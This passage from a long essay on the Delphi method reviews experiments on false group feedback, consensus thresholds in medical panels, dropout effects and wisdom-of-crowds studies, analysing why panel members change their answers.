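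After the first round, the organisers replaced the real ratings for one goal, minimising construction and operating costs, with invented ratings that had a much lower mean. They picked this goal because it was important and the class already seemed to agree on it, so they expected the false result to surprise most people. They gave participants only the numbers, with no written comments.

A number of participants lowered their ratings towards the false mean, rather than ignoring it or raising their ratings to pull the group back up. In the third round, after participants had seen the real results of the second, the ratings returned most of the way to their original level but stayed slightly lower.

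The published mean rating for cost fell from 6.14 in the first round to 5.86 in the fourth, a drop of 0.28, or about six points in total across 21 people. The drop is small, and some ratings changed more with honest feedback. The rating for preserving the recreational and social environment, for example, rose by 0.90. But cost was the only one of the nine goals whose mean fell. Seven rose and one stayed the same, and the average rise across those eight was about 0.3. If cost would otherwise have risen by the same amount, the lasting effect of the false feedback was closer to 0.6. Nobody can know whether it would have, because no second class rated the same goals with honest feedback throughout.

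The evidence is stronger for a shift in the second round than for a lasting one. Scheibe and colleagues measured how much the distribution of ratings for each goal changed between rounds, as a share of the group. They treated changes under 15% as noise, because about 15% of people changed their rating even when it was already the most popular one. For cost, the change between the first two rounds was 38%, the largest for any goal and equivalent to about eight people changing their ratings. Between the second and third rounds it was 14%, or about three people.

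These numbers don't quite fit the description of a near-complete return. If the distribution moved by eight people and then back by at most three, the third round must still have differed from the first by at least five. This assumes that the 38% compares the second round with the true first-round ratings, not the altered ones. Some of the difference was probably ordinary convergence, with both high and low ratings moving inwards, which would barely change the mean. Over the four rounds, the standard deviation for cost fell from 1.77 to 1.49. It also fell for each of the other eight goals, so a reader could not have told from the final spreads alone which goal the organisers had interfered with.

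Scheibe and colleagues explained the return by social comfort. The real second-round ratings were higher than the false ones, so participants who saw them may have thought the group was moving toward their original position and that it was safe to go back to it. This is plausible, but the participants were studying transport planning and may also have had their own opinions about cost, which a single odd chart may have weakened without replacing.

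### Sixty officers and some irregular shapes

An experiment at Portland State University, completed in 1977, had a much better design. Two groups of thirty US Air Force officers, all MBA students, completed a Delphi exercise on thirty factual items. One group received false statistics on fifteen of the items, and the other group received them on the remaining fifteen. Each group served as the control for the other, so the experimenter could compare genuine and false feedback on every item. In the transport class, the ratings for cost might have changed because of something about cost itself. That explanation is much less plausible here, because each item appeared under both conditions.

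The experimenter was highly successful at getting the panels to produce chosen values, and more so with additional rounds. The false statistics also significantly affected how far the answers converged and how stable they became. A similar exercise with other officers, on questions of value instead, gave results in the same direction.

The value exercise is the more troubling of the two for anyone who wants to use Delphi to set goals. The objection to Dalkey's convergence test was that a panel might settle around almost any plausible value, and in this exercise the experimenter could largely choose that value in advance.

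People may follow a false median even when they have the expertise to work out a reasonable answer themselves. In *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, Tolon (2005) asked people with a background in mathematics to estimate the areas of irregular shapes, and judged that they had more than enough expertise for the task. Most still tended to move towards an invented group response, and the effect grew over the rounds. Tolon concluded that being qualified in a subject is not enough to make someone a good Delphi panelist.

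This may be a little unfair to the mathematicians, since knowing how to calculate an area doesn't necessarily make someone good at judging one by eye. But they had the shapes in front of them, unlike a panelist forecasting the state of home communications in twenty years. If people give up some of their own judgment about shapes they can see, they probably give up at least as much when forecasting.

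The comparisons of experts with other people that OBrien collected give little reason to think that experts would respond differently to false feedback. An earlier Delphi study had asked 58 senior scientists and science administrators how technology would change American values. When Welty put the same questions to 192 engineering students, and later to 43 sociology students, neither group's judgments differed significantly from the experts'. Another study compared 26 specialists in communications and related fields with 25 housewives and found remarkably few differences in their forecasts for communication services in the home. OBrien found one exception, in health planning, where experts produced considerably better plans than consumers did. None of these studies used false feedback, so they cannot show that experts would be swayed by it. But they suggest that many Delphi questions are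 too broad for expertise to help much, and a number shown to the panel should have the most influence on questions like these.

Officers who received false statistics became less confident overall, whatever their original confidence, whereas Tolon's participants mostly became more confident as the rounds went on. Dalkey had suggested using a panel's average confidence, along with its spread, to judge how far to trust the result. The officers' falling confidence might have served as a warning, but a policymaker looking at Tolon's panel would have seen it grow more confident as it moved towards an invented number.

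### Why later rounds undid one deception and strengthened the others

Later rounds mostly removed the effect of the false result in the transport class but increased it among the officers and the mathematicians. This is probably because the transport class saw only one false result and then real ones, while the others presumably kept receiving false figures.

Suppose a panel's true mean is 6.14, as it was for cost, and the organiser reports a mean of 4 (an invented figure). In each round, people might move halfway to the reported mean from either their *original* rating or their *latest* one. The panel's mean would then change as follows.

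| What the organiser reports | People start from | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 once, then the true means | Original rating | 6.1 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| 4 once, then the true means | Latest rating | 6.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 4 every time | Original rating | 6.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 4 every time | Latest rating | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

The top row looks a lot like the transport class's results, with a clear shift, a return and a small displacement that lasts into the fourth round. The final figure is close to the real one only by luck, because the false mean is made up. The bottom row looks like the results from the officers and Tolon's participants, with an effect that grows. Neither rule fits both patterns. People would produce both if they gave some weight to their original opinion and some to their latest answer, which seems a reasonable guess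 about what they do.

On this account, a determined organiser could achieve more than the transport experiment shows, because its organisers stopped after one false report. By the same reasoning, a panel should mostly recover from an honest mistake, such as a median miscalculated once and then reported correctly, if its members still remember why they gave their first answers. Members who have forgotten their reasons, or never had any, have nothing to draw them back to those answers.

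### What following a false result proves

A false-feedback experiment shows that a displayed number is enough to move a group and can draw its answers together without any new insight, since an invented result contains none. Sackman's argument depended on this, but his only support for it was Sherif's dark-room experiment. He also needed to show that panels given real results converge for the same reason, which these experiments do not establish. When panel members also exchange reasons, convergence could come from the reasons or from the displayed number. The transport organisers sent out the altered chart without comments, so their experiment showed what the number could do alone.

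Information can move panels too, as Dalkey and colleagues found when they added a relevant fact to the feedback. A more informative experiment would give every panel the same true fact, but report the real median to some panels and a false one to others. If both sets of panels then reached nearly the same answer, the ratio introduced earlier (the change in the final median divided by the change in the reported one) would be close to zero, and Sackman would be wrong about panels of that kind. If the panels given the false median stayed far from the others, he would be mostly right.

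People who follow a false median are often being reasonable. Suppose 21 people are equally good at estimating something and their errors are independent. Each of them should then give their own answer a weight of only 1/21 and move about 95% of the way to the average of the other 20. Someone who did this would be using the evidence perfectly, but an organiser who lied about the average could move their answer almost anywhere. By that standard, the halfway move in the table is smaller than it should be. Most organisers report results truthfully, and the participants had no particular reason to think that these ones were lying.

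This defence doesn't cover people who can check the answer for themselves. A mathematician who has laid a grid over a shape and counted the squares should want to know how the rest of the panel got a different area before changing their own answer. The defence also doesn't easily cover the growing effect of repeated rounds. The first report of a group's median gives each member evidence from up to 20 other opinions. The second reflects mostly the same opinions, now adjusted towards the first report, so anyone who moves just as far again is counting the same evidence twice. A median that stays put does suggest that other people have reconsidered and still believe it, but reconsidering for 19 seconds is weak evidence, and a panelist can't know how long the others took.

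The defence is weakest for questions of value. A planner might reasonably treat classmates' ratings of cost as evidence, because they may have noticed a problem that an expensive road causes. But if the rating is supposed to express the planner's own priorities, the group's mean is not evidence of what those are.

Scheibe and colleagues' class questionnaires suggest that much of the movement did not come from learning, at least among the people who moved most. The questionnaires covered all nine goals, so they mostly concern honest feedback. Participants whose third-round ratings were closest to the most popular answer were less likely to say that they had got ideas from the feedback or had managed to get their own across. They were also less satisfied with the results. People who follow a group because it has taught them something should report the opposite. Confidence and experience, measured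 beforehand, hardly predicted who would move, although people who felt they knew least should have been the most likely to defer to those who were better informed. With 21 participants and many correlations, some of these results could be due to chance, and dissatisfaction might have come before conformity as easily as after it.

Scheibe and colleagues thought that anonymity might be part of the problem. RAND had introduced it to protect people from group pressure, but it also makes it easier for them to give in, since nobody will ask them to defend the new answer. They might "capitulate, but only on paper", and go back to their original opinions after the exercise. The pace made this more likely, because the class completed three rounds of ratings in one two-hour session and had little time to write down reasons, so the feedback they received was mostly charts.

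Their remedy was to stop once the distribution of answers changes by less than 15% between rounds, even if it has two separate peaks, rather than continue until the panel agrees. This would deal with Sackman's complaint about tired holdouts, who could end the exercise without giving in. It would not protect a panel from a false median, which can also produce stable answers, but whoever has to act on the results would at least see any lasting disagreement. Scheibe and colleagues worried that a city could otherwise design a programme around priorities that its participants had never really held, and leave them dissatisfied.

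## Why members of forecasting and medical panels change their answers

Organisers rarely give their panels false feedback. When the feedback is true, the members who know most may keep their answers while the others move towards them. Whether the later rounds improve the result then depends on who changes their answers. Forecasting panels are easier to judge, because researchers can eventually compare the forecasts with what happened. Medical panels, which account for most published Delphi studies, often rate things that have no right answer.

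### Twelve wins to two

The evidence usually cited to show that Delphi works is a review by Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999), *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, which counted the studies that had compared Delphi groups with alternatives. Rowe and Wright also worked on most of the forecasting experiments described below. One alternative was the "statistical group", in which the organiser combines the answers of people who never see one another's. Delphi did better than statistical groups in 12 studies and worse in 2, with 2 ties. It did better than ordinary meetings in 5 studies and worse in 1, again with 2 ties. Later papers don't always copy these figures correctly. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, give the first result as 23 studies with 2 ties, and leave out the studies in which Delphi did worse.

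If Delphi had no advantage and every study without a tie were a coin toss, a result at least as good as 12 to 2 would occur less than 1% of the time. The same calculation for the 5 to 1 result against meetings gives about 11%, so that evidence is much weaker. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. They also warned that laboratory studies often departed from the original idea of Delphi, for example in the panelists' expertise and the feedback they got, and thought that an ideally run panel might do better.

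If a panel's final answer is more accurate than a simple average of its initial answers, the later rounds helped, but the panel may have improved without anyone learning anything. As Dalkey's holdouts and swingers illustrated, a group's average can improve when its less accurate members merely drift towards the rest.

### Who moves, and whether it helps

This explanation of Delphi's success is called the "theory of errors". Rowe and Wright (1996) found general support for it in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting*, which compared three Delphi-like procedures, one of them without feedback. They measured forecasters' confidence, their self-rated and actual expertise, and how much they wanted the forecast outcomes, then examined how these related to accuracy and to willingness to change their forecasts.

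Accuracy rose under all three procedures, including the one without feedback, though Rowe and Wright thought the similar results came from different processes. Feedback may still improve accuracy further. Gürçay and colleagues report that in *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005), feedback of both kinds, statistics and arguments, improved accuracy compared with no feedback. The two results are compatible if rethinking helps a little and feedback helps more.

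Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, argued that a panel succeeds only if the members further from the truth change their opinions more than those closer to it, and mostly in the right direction. They warned that a confident panelist may sway others without knowing more, and that a majority can lead a correct minority to change its answer. But research on people who receive advice also shows that they usually give their own opinion too much weight and change it less than they should. A panel can therefore conform too much and be too stubborn, possibly on the same question. Bolger and Wright recommended having panelists explain their reasoning at length and using those explanations as the feedback.

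Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, tested what happens when people see reasons as well as answers. They recruited 252 people online and asked each ten yes-or-no questions about coming events, such as whether Putin would send troops into another country's territory. Participants gave an answer, a reason and a confidence level. They then saw between 6 and 18 answers with reasons, drawn from 30 earlier participants, and could change their own answer. Two thirds of the answers they saw always disagreed with theirs. For half the participants, all the answers on one side came with versions of a single reason, while the other half saw three different reasons for each side.

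People changed little more than one answer in ten. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out, and neither the size of the group nor the variety of reasons significantly affected accuracy. People changed their answers slightly less often in groups of 10 than in groups of 7, but the rate rose again in groups of 13 to 19. Bolger and colleagues speculate that people weigh the reasons in a small group, are overwhelmed by them in a larger one, and follow the majority when the group is larger still. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking changed more answers. Initial confidence made no difference, although an earlier study of Australian rules football forecasts, which Bolger and colleagues cite, had supported the idea that less confident people are more likely to change.

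This result is weak evidence against Delphi because the experimenters created an artificial majority that disagreed with every participant, right or wrong. The majority therefore contained no information about what would happen. In effect, this was another test of false feedback, and most people resisted it. Only the reasons could have helped participants decide whether to change their answers.

There is some sign that the reasons helped. On eight of the ten questions, most participants' first answers were right, so more answers could get worse than could improve. If two thirds of the first answers were right, and people had switched at the same rate whether they were right or wrong, harmful changes would have outnumbered helpful ones by two to one. The numbers were about equal, so on that assumption people with wrong answers switched about twice as often. Bolger and Wright hoped for this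 pattern, although people may also hold wrong answers more loosely for reasons unrelated to what they read. In a real panel, the majority would usually have been right on these questions, so following it would have helped too.

### How a percentage becomes a consensus

Much of the medical work concerns core outcome sets, which are agreed minimum lists of results, such as survival or pain, that every trial of treatments for a given condition should measure. Patients and health professionals typically score each candidate outcome from 1 (unimportant) to 9 (essential), see a summary of the scores and then score it again. The organiser then applies a threshold. *A core outcome set for localised prostate cancer effectiveness trials* uses a typical rule, under which an outcome reaches "consensus in" if more than 70% of participants score it from 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% score it from 1 to 3.

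Such a rule turns a spread of ratings into a yes or a no, and the result can have little to do with how closely people agree. If 13 members of a 20-person panel give an outcome a 7 and the other seven give it a 6, they nearly agree, but there is no consensus because only 65% rate it high enough. If 15 give it a 9, three give it a 5 and two give it a 1, there is consensus, although two people think the outcome is worthless. In the first panel, consensus can be reached if just two members move from 6 to 7.

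A consensus threshold limits the organiser's discretion if it is set before the ratings come in. In *Defining consensus*, Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014) took a random sample of 100 Delphi studies from 2000 to 2009. In 86 of them the researchers concluded that the panel had reached consensus, but only 42 of those had set a threshold in advance. Someone who chooses a threshold after seeing the ratings can usually find one that the panel has met. However, most of the studies did not simply keep going until the panel agreed. Seventy stopped after a set number of rounds, and consensus played a part in the decision to stop in only 23.

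Delphi studies still vary widely in how they define consensus. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 studies published between 2018 and 2021, and 81% of them defined consensus as a minimum percentage of agreement. That minimum ranged from 40% to 100%, with a median of 75%. The rating scale also affects how much consensus a study finds. Schifano and Niederberger describe a comparison of three scales with the same 75% cut-off, in which a nine-point scale produced the most consensus and a five-point scale the least, partly because the number of points that counted as agreement differed between scales.

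How organisers handle borderline items can also tilt the result. In *Practice Areas, Skills, and Core Competencies of Advanced Practice Physiotherapists*, a protocol for a German panel, items with at least 70% agreement go into the final set, items with 30% or less drop out, and the panel rates the rest again. An item that just misses 70% therefore gets another try, but one that just reaches it is not rated again. Suppose an item has a one-in-three chance of reaching 70% in any round, purely because people's ratings vary randomly. With two tries, its chance rises to five in nine. This overstates the effect, because real ratings are not independent between rounds, but the tilt is always towards consensus.

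Even a measure that avoids thresholds may partly reflect how willing people are to go along with the group. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, simulated a three-round survey 1,000 times, varying the panel's size, the number of questions and how far the experts conformed to group opinion. Conformity had a large effect on seven of the nine indices, while the number of questions hardly mattered. The interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers) was one of the two indices that conformity affected least, but the most sensitive to panel size. These results depend on how the simulated experts behaved, but they show that a high consensus score need not mean that a panel has learned much.

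### Half the ratings change

Medical panelists revise far more often than Bolger's forecasters did, partly because their rating scale allows small changes. A doctor can go from 5 to 6 without giving up very much, whereas a forecaster who goes from "yes" to "no" has reversed a position.

In *Nature and Predictors of Response Changes in Modified-Delphi Panels*, Khodyakov and Chen examined 1,846 ratings that 55 people gave before and after an online discussion. People moved 28% of the ratings towards the group's median, moved 19% away from it, and left the rest unchanged, so about 60% of the changes were towards the median. The median's influence doesn't easily explain the other 40%. Some of those changes must reflect independent thinking, and some are probably plain inconsistency. Inconsistency can also produce convergence, because someone who gives an unusually high rating one week will tend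 to give a lower one the next, whatever the group says. Without a comparison group that rated twice and saw nothing in between, we can't tell how much of the 60% came from the median's influence, independent thinking or inconsistency.

How much panelists took part in the discussion predicted whether they changed a rating and in which direction. Khodyakov and Chen conclude that organisers should encourage panelists to explain their views. That seems sensible, but panelists chose how much to take part, and those who wrote a lot may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their ratings.

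Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, measured how far members moved toward their panel's median. They had 346 English clinicians in 20 panels rate whether four treatments, including cognitive behavioural therapy and antidepressants, were appropriate for chronic fatigue syndrome, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic back pain. For every point a clinician's first rating was above the panel's median, the second rating tended to be 0.3 of a point lower than the first. Someone who gave a 9 when the median was 5 would come down to about 7.8. Some of this shift, too, is probably inconsistency.

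The design also varied whether panels received a review of the research literature. Clinicians who had the review moved their ratings 0.16 of a point further in favour of treatment than those who did not. This is a sign of real agreement, since the review bore directly on the question, but the effect is small. A clinician only one point from the median typically moved nearly twice as far just by coming back towards the group.

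Profession mattered more than age or sex. Mental health professionals initially favoured cognitive behavioural therapy much more than general practitioners did, and they moved slightly further in its favour between rounds, so the feedback did not close the gap. A panel with more mental health professionals would have reached a different median. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to developing core outcome sets, likewise notes that if patients and professionals disagree and the organiser pools their scores, the result depends on how many of each are on the panel.

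### What people say about their own changes

Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, asked people why they had changed their scores in three surveys to choose core outcomes for trials in anal, stomach and prostate cancer. They collected 2,298 reasons and could sort 2,068 of them into categories. The most common was having had time to reflect (23%), followed by "vicarious thinking" (21%), which meant trying to see an outcome's importance from someone else's position. Of the 424 vicarious-thinking reasons, 291 (14% of all the sorted reasons) mentioned the influence of other participants' scores.

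Some panel members gave time to reflect as a reason for changing their answers, which fits Dalkey's finding that people converge even when they see no feedback. Time to reflect made up 16% of the reasons in the survey with a four-week gap between rounds, 25% with eight weeks and 38% with nineteen weeks. Three surveys about different diseases can't establish a trend, but organisers could easily test whether a longer gap increases this share.

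The 14% is probably too low. People may not notice that others have influenced them, as most of Sherif's participants did not, and they would rather say they thought it over than admit they followed others. Many also gave no reason. In the stomach cancer survey, the largest of the three, only 29% of the people the researchers counted as eligible gave one.

When people said whose scores they had followed, they mentioned patients' scores 103 times and professionals' scores 14 times. In all three surveys, vicarious thinking was more common among professionals than among patients. A surgeon who raises the score for an outcome because patients care about it has learned something relevant, since the list is supposed to reflect what matters to patients. This is the most defensible form of informational influence, and there is a good case that the resulting agreement is real, though it would still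 fail a false-feedback test.

### Two true summaries, two different lists

An organiser can change what a panel sees without inventing any feedback. In *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016) ran experiments inside three projects, on bowel cancer surgery, oesophageal cancer surgery and breast reconstruction. After the first round, they randomly assigned patients and professionals to receive true feedback showing either only their own group's scores or both groups' scores side by side.

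People revised about half their ratings, and by similar amounts, whichever summary they saw. Professionals in the oesophagus project revised over three quarters, again regardless of the summary. But between 3% and 22% of items, depending on the project and the group, were kept under one kind of feedback and not under the other. For bowel surgery, for example, patients initially scored passing blood at about 7 and professionals at about 5. After feedback, 79% of patients who saw only other patients' scores rated it as essential, compared with 55% of those who also saw the professionals' scores, which was below the 70% threshold.

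Other differences were harder to explain. Professionals scored the number of lymph nodes removed higher than patients did, yet patients who saw the professionals' scores were less likely to rate it as essential than patients who did not. Chance must explain some of these results. The bowel surgery trial had only about 40 patients in each arm, and two groups that small would disagree about a few borderline items even with identical feedback. For about a third of the items on which the arms reached different results, the percentages of patients rating the item essential differed by less than five points.

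The most consistent result was that patients and professionals agreed more when they saw both groups' scores. Those who saw both sets agreed on whether to keep 74% to 94% of items, compared with 65% to 82% among those who saw only their own group's. Brookes and colleagues recommend showing everyone both sets. That seems fair, but the organiser is then choosing the feedback that yields more agreement. According to Schifano and Niederberger, a later randomised study by MacLennan and colleagues did not confirm the effects, so the effects may depend on the panel.

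Other experiments have varied whether people see numbers. Brookes and colleagues describe one by Meijering and Tobi, in which some participants received only the reasons for others' answers and some also received summary statistics. Both groups changed their answers by similar amounts, but the group without statistics ended up agreeing less. The reasons seem to have been enough to make people reconsider, while the statistics helped them converge. Schifano and Niederberger also report a finding by Barrios and colleagues that people were more likely to move towards the group when they saw that over 75% of it already agreed. If so, an item that passes a common threshold for agreement will tend to gain more support simply because people can see that it has passed.

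### Seven people out of twelve

Percentages can also change because different people answered. Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007), in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, asked 12 students of nursing, occupational therapy and physiotherapy how far they agreed with eight statements about teamwork. All 12 answered in the first and third rounds, but two missed the second. The published percentages for two of the statements correspond to these numbers of people:

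| | Round 1 (12 people) | Round 2 (10 people) | Round 3 (12 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 4: agree | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Statement 4: no opinion | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Statement 4: disagree | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Statement 3: agree | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Statement 3: no opinion | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Statement 3: disagree | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Disagreement with statement 4 fell from 42% to 20% and then to zero. The 20% is uncertain because two students were absent. If they had answered, it could have been between 17% (if neither disagreed) and 33% (if both did). Everyone was back by the time disagreement reached zero, so absences didn't affect that figure.

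But the students may not have been answering the same question in each round. Between rounds, Holey and colleagues reworded statements where they thought it appropriate, "with the aim of moving towards consensus". The fourth of the sample statements they print is that the frequency of team meetings is the single most critical factor in collaborative teamwork. If this was statement 4, an organiser could have got all five objectors to agree, without changing anyone's mind, by replacing "the single most critical factor" with "an important factor". Rewording can be a good way to find out what people agree on, but it means that a fall from 42% to zero doesn't measure persuasion.

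Statement 3 is a clearer case. Seven students agreed with it in every round, but the percentage went from 58 to 70 and back to 58 because two students missed the second round. A panel that used a 70% threshold and stopped after two rounds would have announced a consensus. Both of the absent students disagreed in the third round, so overall disagreement rose from 30% to 33% between the last two rounds, even though it fell from three people to two among the ten students who answered every time.

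Unlike Holey's absent students, people who leave a panel usually don't come back. In the surveys that Fish and colleagues studied, between 9% and 31% of participants dropped out after the first round. Such losses matter more when those who leave aren't a random selection, and Brookes and colleagues cite the 2005 study by Rowe, Wright and McColl as evidence that people with minority opinions are more likely to go. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned*, a comparison of surveys and Delphi studies, warns that a final consensus comes only from those who complete every round.

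Some organisers now check who has left, though not always in the most useful way. In *Delphi consensus of specialist radiologists on imaging criteria for gadolinium contrast use*, 14 of 21 radiologists continued to the second round. The researchers compared them with the seven who left by seniority, specialty, experience and region, found no consistent pattern, and concluded that the losses had probably not changed the panel much. Whether the seven had given different answers matters more. If none of them had supported a statement, its support could rise from 12 of 21 (57%) to 12 of 14 (86%) without anyone changing their mind. An organiser who can link people's answers across rounds can check for this by recalculating the first-round result for only those who stayed.

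### Standards that people have to accept

Organisers of medical panels have a reasonable answer to much of this. Brookes and colleagues point out that nobody can assess how accurate a core outcome set is, because there is no correct one, and that some degree of consensus is therefore paramount. Such a set is meant to get researchers to measure the same things, so that others can combine their results. Patients would be better off if every trial of bowel surgery measured the same slightly arbitrary list of outcomes than if every trial measured a different list. A median that draws panel members together helps achieve this consistency.

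This defence works best when the choice is arbitrary, and most of these choices are only partly arbitrary. A list that leaves out an outcome patients care about is a worse list, even if everyone on the panel has accepted it. The defence is weaker still for panels like Carpenter's. Whether cognitive behavioural therapy improves the physical functioning of someone with irritable bowel syndrome is a question of fact, and if clinicians agree on the wrong answer, they will all treat people badly. Agreement is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed expert judgments that could be compared with what happened, and concluded that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

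The people who must accept and use a standard are mostly not on the panel that set it. Between 7% and 9% of the clinicians whom Carpenter and colleagues invited took part in the first round. The rest saw no feedback and had no median to move towards. Even panelists may state agreement with a result they do not accept, as some of the transport students seem to have done. A fall in the spread of ratings is a poor measure of acceptance. An organiser who wants acceptance could measure it directly, by asking panelists some months later whether they still support the standard and asking outsiders whether they would use it.

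Wright and Rowe conclude in *Group-based judgmental forecasting* that changes of opinion are most likely to be appropriate when a group is varied and its minority has some protection. Protecting a minority reduces agreement somewhat in the short run, but people who have had a proper hearing may find the result easier to live with.

### Stopping when people stop moving

Scheibe and colleagues recommended ending a panel when its answers are stable, whether or not the members agree. Suppose a panel of 20 splits evenly over a statement, and another round leaves the numbers the same. Under this rule, the organiser has finished and can report that the panel is evenly divided. If the rule required agreement, the organiser would have failed and would have to run another round, reword the statement or drop it.

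The German physiotherapy protocol would not show that division, because it excludes any item that still has between 31% and 69% agreement after the last round. Someone who reads only the final list can't tell whether a missing item divided the panel evenly or had almost no support.

A panel can also reach agreement while its members are still changing some of their answers. Holey and colleagues had students rank eight statements by importance as well as rate them, and measured how closely each student's rankings matched from one round to the next. They used a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. Statement 4 went from being tied for the most disagreement to having none, but its kappa between the last two rounds was 0.49, the lowest of the eight. The students had come to agree that the statement was true while they were still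 changing their minds about how important it was.

Stability is hard to measure because totals can hide changes of mind. If five people on a 20-person panel switch from yes to no and five others switch from no to yes, the totals stay the same although half the panel has changed its mind. Holey and colleagues therefore prefer to track individuals. They criticise an older method, the chi-squared test, because it checks whether the overall pattern of answers depends on the round, not whether people have kept their answers. Dropout also makes stability harder to judge. *Toward an Occupational Justice–Informed Vocational Rehabilitation Framework for Mental Health Service Users*, a Namibian study, treats the small differences between its two rounds as a sign of stable opinion, but acknowledges that the panel's drop from 11 people to eight could have influenced the consensus.

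Stability also doesn't show that people have good reasons for their final answers, since they may just want to look consistent. In a randomised experiment described by Schifano and Niederberger, Meijering and Tobi found that experts changed their judgments less often when they could see their answers from the previous round. Many organisers show people their previous answers as a courtesy. This makes a panel look more settled, but in that experiment it had no detectable effect on the final consensus.

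## Estimation crowds that can see each other's answers

Unlike the organisers of most medical panels, researchers who study crowds of estimators can look up the right answers, as Dalkey could, and they often recruit hundreds of participants. The average of many independent guesses tends to be closer to the truth than most of the individual guesses, because guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low. This "wisdom of crowds" could disappear if people see one another's guesses and start making the same mistakes.

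### How many murders were there in Switzerland?

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), reports the experiment that did most to establish this worry. They asked 144 students at ETH Zurich, in 12 sessions of 12, to estimate six quantities: the population density of Switzerland, the length of its border with Italy, the number of new inhabitants Zurich had gained in 2006, and the numbers of murders, rapes and assaults the Swiss authorities had registered that year.

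Each student sat in a closed cubicle and answered six questions five times each. For two of the questions, they saw nobody else's answers. For another two, they saw the average of all 12 answers after each round. For the remaining two, they saw a chart of everyone's answers from all earlier rounds and a list of the latest ones. Different sessions paired the questions with different kinds of feedback. Students earned money for every answer within 40% of the truth, and more for closer ones, but nothing for agreeing with the others.

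Most guesses were too low, and a few were far too high. On the murder question, for example, the correct answer was 198 and the median first answer was 170, but the average was 838. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured error on a logarithmic scale, as Dalkey had, and used the geometric mean as the crowd's answer, which was 174 for the murder question.

When students could see others' answers, the spread of their answers fell sharply, but the error of the crowd's answer did not fall significantly. Without this feedback, both barely changed.

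The truth also lay nearer the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues put each group's 12 answers in order and gave the group 6 points if the truth lay between the two middle answers, 5 if it took the middle four to enclose it, and so on down to 0 if the truth lay outside the range. Groups with feedback scored about one point lower than groups without it, which means it took about one more answer on each side to enclose the truth.

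Finally, the students' ratings of their own certainty rose more between their first and last answers with feedback than without, although the crowd's answer was not significantly better.

The crowd's error did fall slightly, mainly among students who saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to a coincidence. A few huge guesses had pushed the average well above the truth, so students who moved towards it raised their guesses, most of which had been too low. An organiser could have got the same improvement by showing them an invented number that was much too high.

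Expecting feedback may have affected students' answers before they received any. Their first answers seemed less spread out when they knew the others would see them, mostly on the crime questions. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that students expected to feel uneasy about giving answers far from everyone else's. If so, first-round answers in a Delphi study are not always as independent as they seem.

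### Farrell's objection

A piece of algebra called the diversity prediction theorem connects the crowd's error to the errors of its members. If $x_i$ is person *i*'s answer, $\bar{x}$ the average answer and $\theta$ the truth, then

$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. The three people from the start said 10, 20 and 60 when the truth was 35. Their average is 30, so the crowd's squared error is 25. Their individual squared errors average about 492, and the variance of their answers is about 467. If all three moved to 30, the crowd's squared error would still be 25, but the average squared error of its members would drop from about 492 to 25.

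Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, made roughly this point about the Zurich data. Individual students had become more accurate and would have earned more money, so perhaps they were right to be more confident. Rauhut and the rest of the Zurich team (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, answered that the students had rated their confidence before they learned what they had earned. They added that individual errors were bound to shrink if the spread fell and the crowd's error stayed the same. They worried that an outside decision-maker would see a range of confident answers and assume that the truth lay somewhere inside it.

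Rauhut's point about timing is weak, because a student who moves towards the average of 12 people can expect to be closer to the truth without being told so. Farrell is right that some extra confidence was reasonable. But this kind of individual improvement is not evidence that the group has learned anything. If the truth had been 1,000 instead of 35, the three people who moved to 30 would have cut their average squared error by the same 467. When people converge on their own average, the reduction is the same wherever the truth is.

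### Unequal revisions and central people

Six years later, an experiment with far more people found that the crowd's answer could improve too. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal, the sweets in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. They put people in groups of 40, paid them for accuracy and had everyone answer three times. Thirteen groups were decentralised networks, in which everyone had the same number of connections, and each person saw the average answer of four others after each round. In each of another 13 groups, 39 people saw only the answer of one central person, who saw the average of theirs. Eight control groups saw no one else's answers.

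In the decentralised groups, the error of the average estimate fell by about 10%, and it fell in 12 of the 13. In the control groups it did not change significantly, so the chance to revise an answer doesn't explain the improvement.

The average improved because people whose first answers were less accurate made larger revisions. If everyone had moved the same fraction of the way towards the answers they saw, the average would have stayed where it was. Some of this pattern is automatic, since people with extreme answers have further to move towards their neighbours. But it remained when Becker and colleagues compared people who were equally far from the answers they had been shown. They also measured it separately for each question, so differences between questions can't explain it, as they might explain Dalkey's similar finding.

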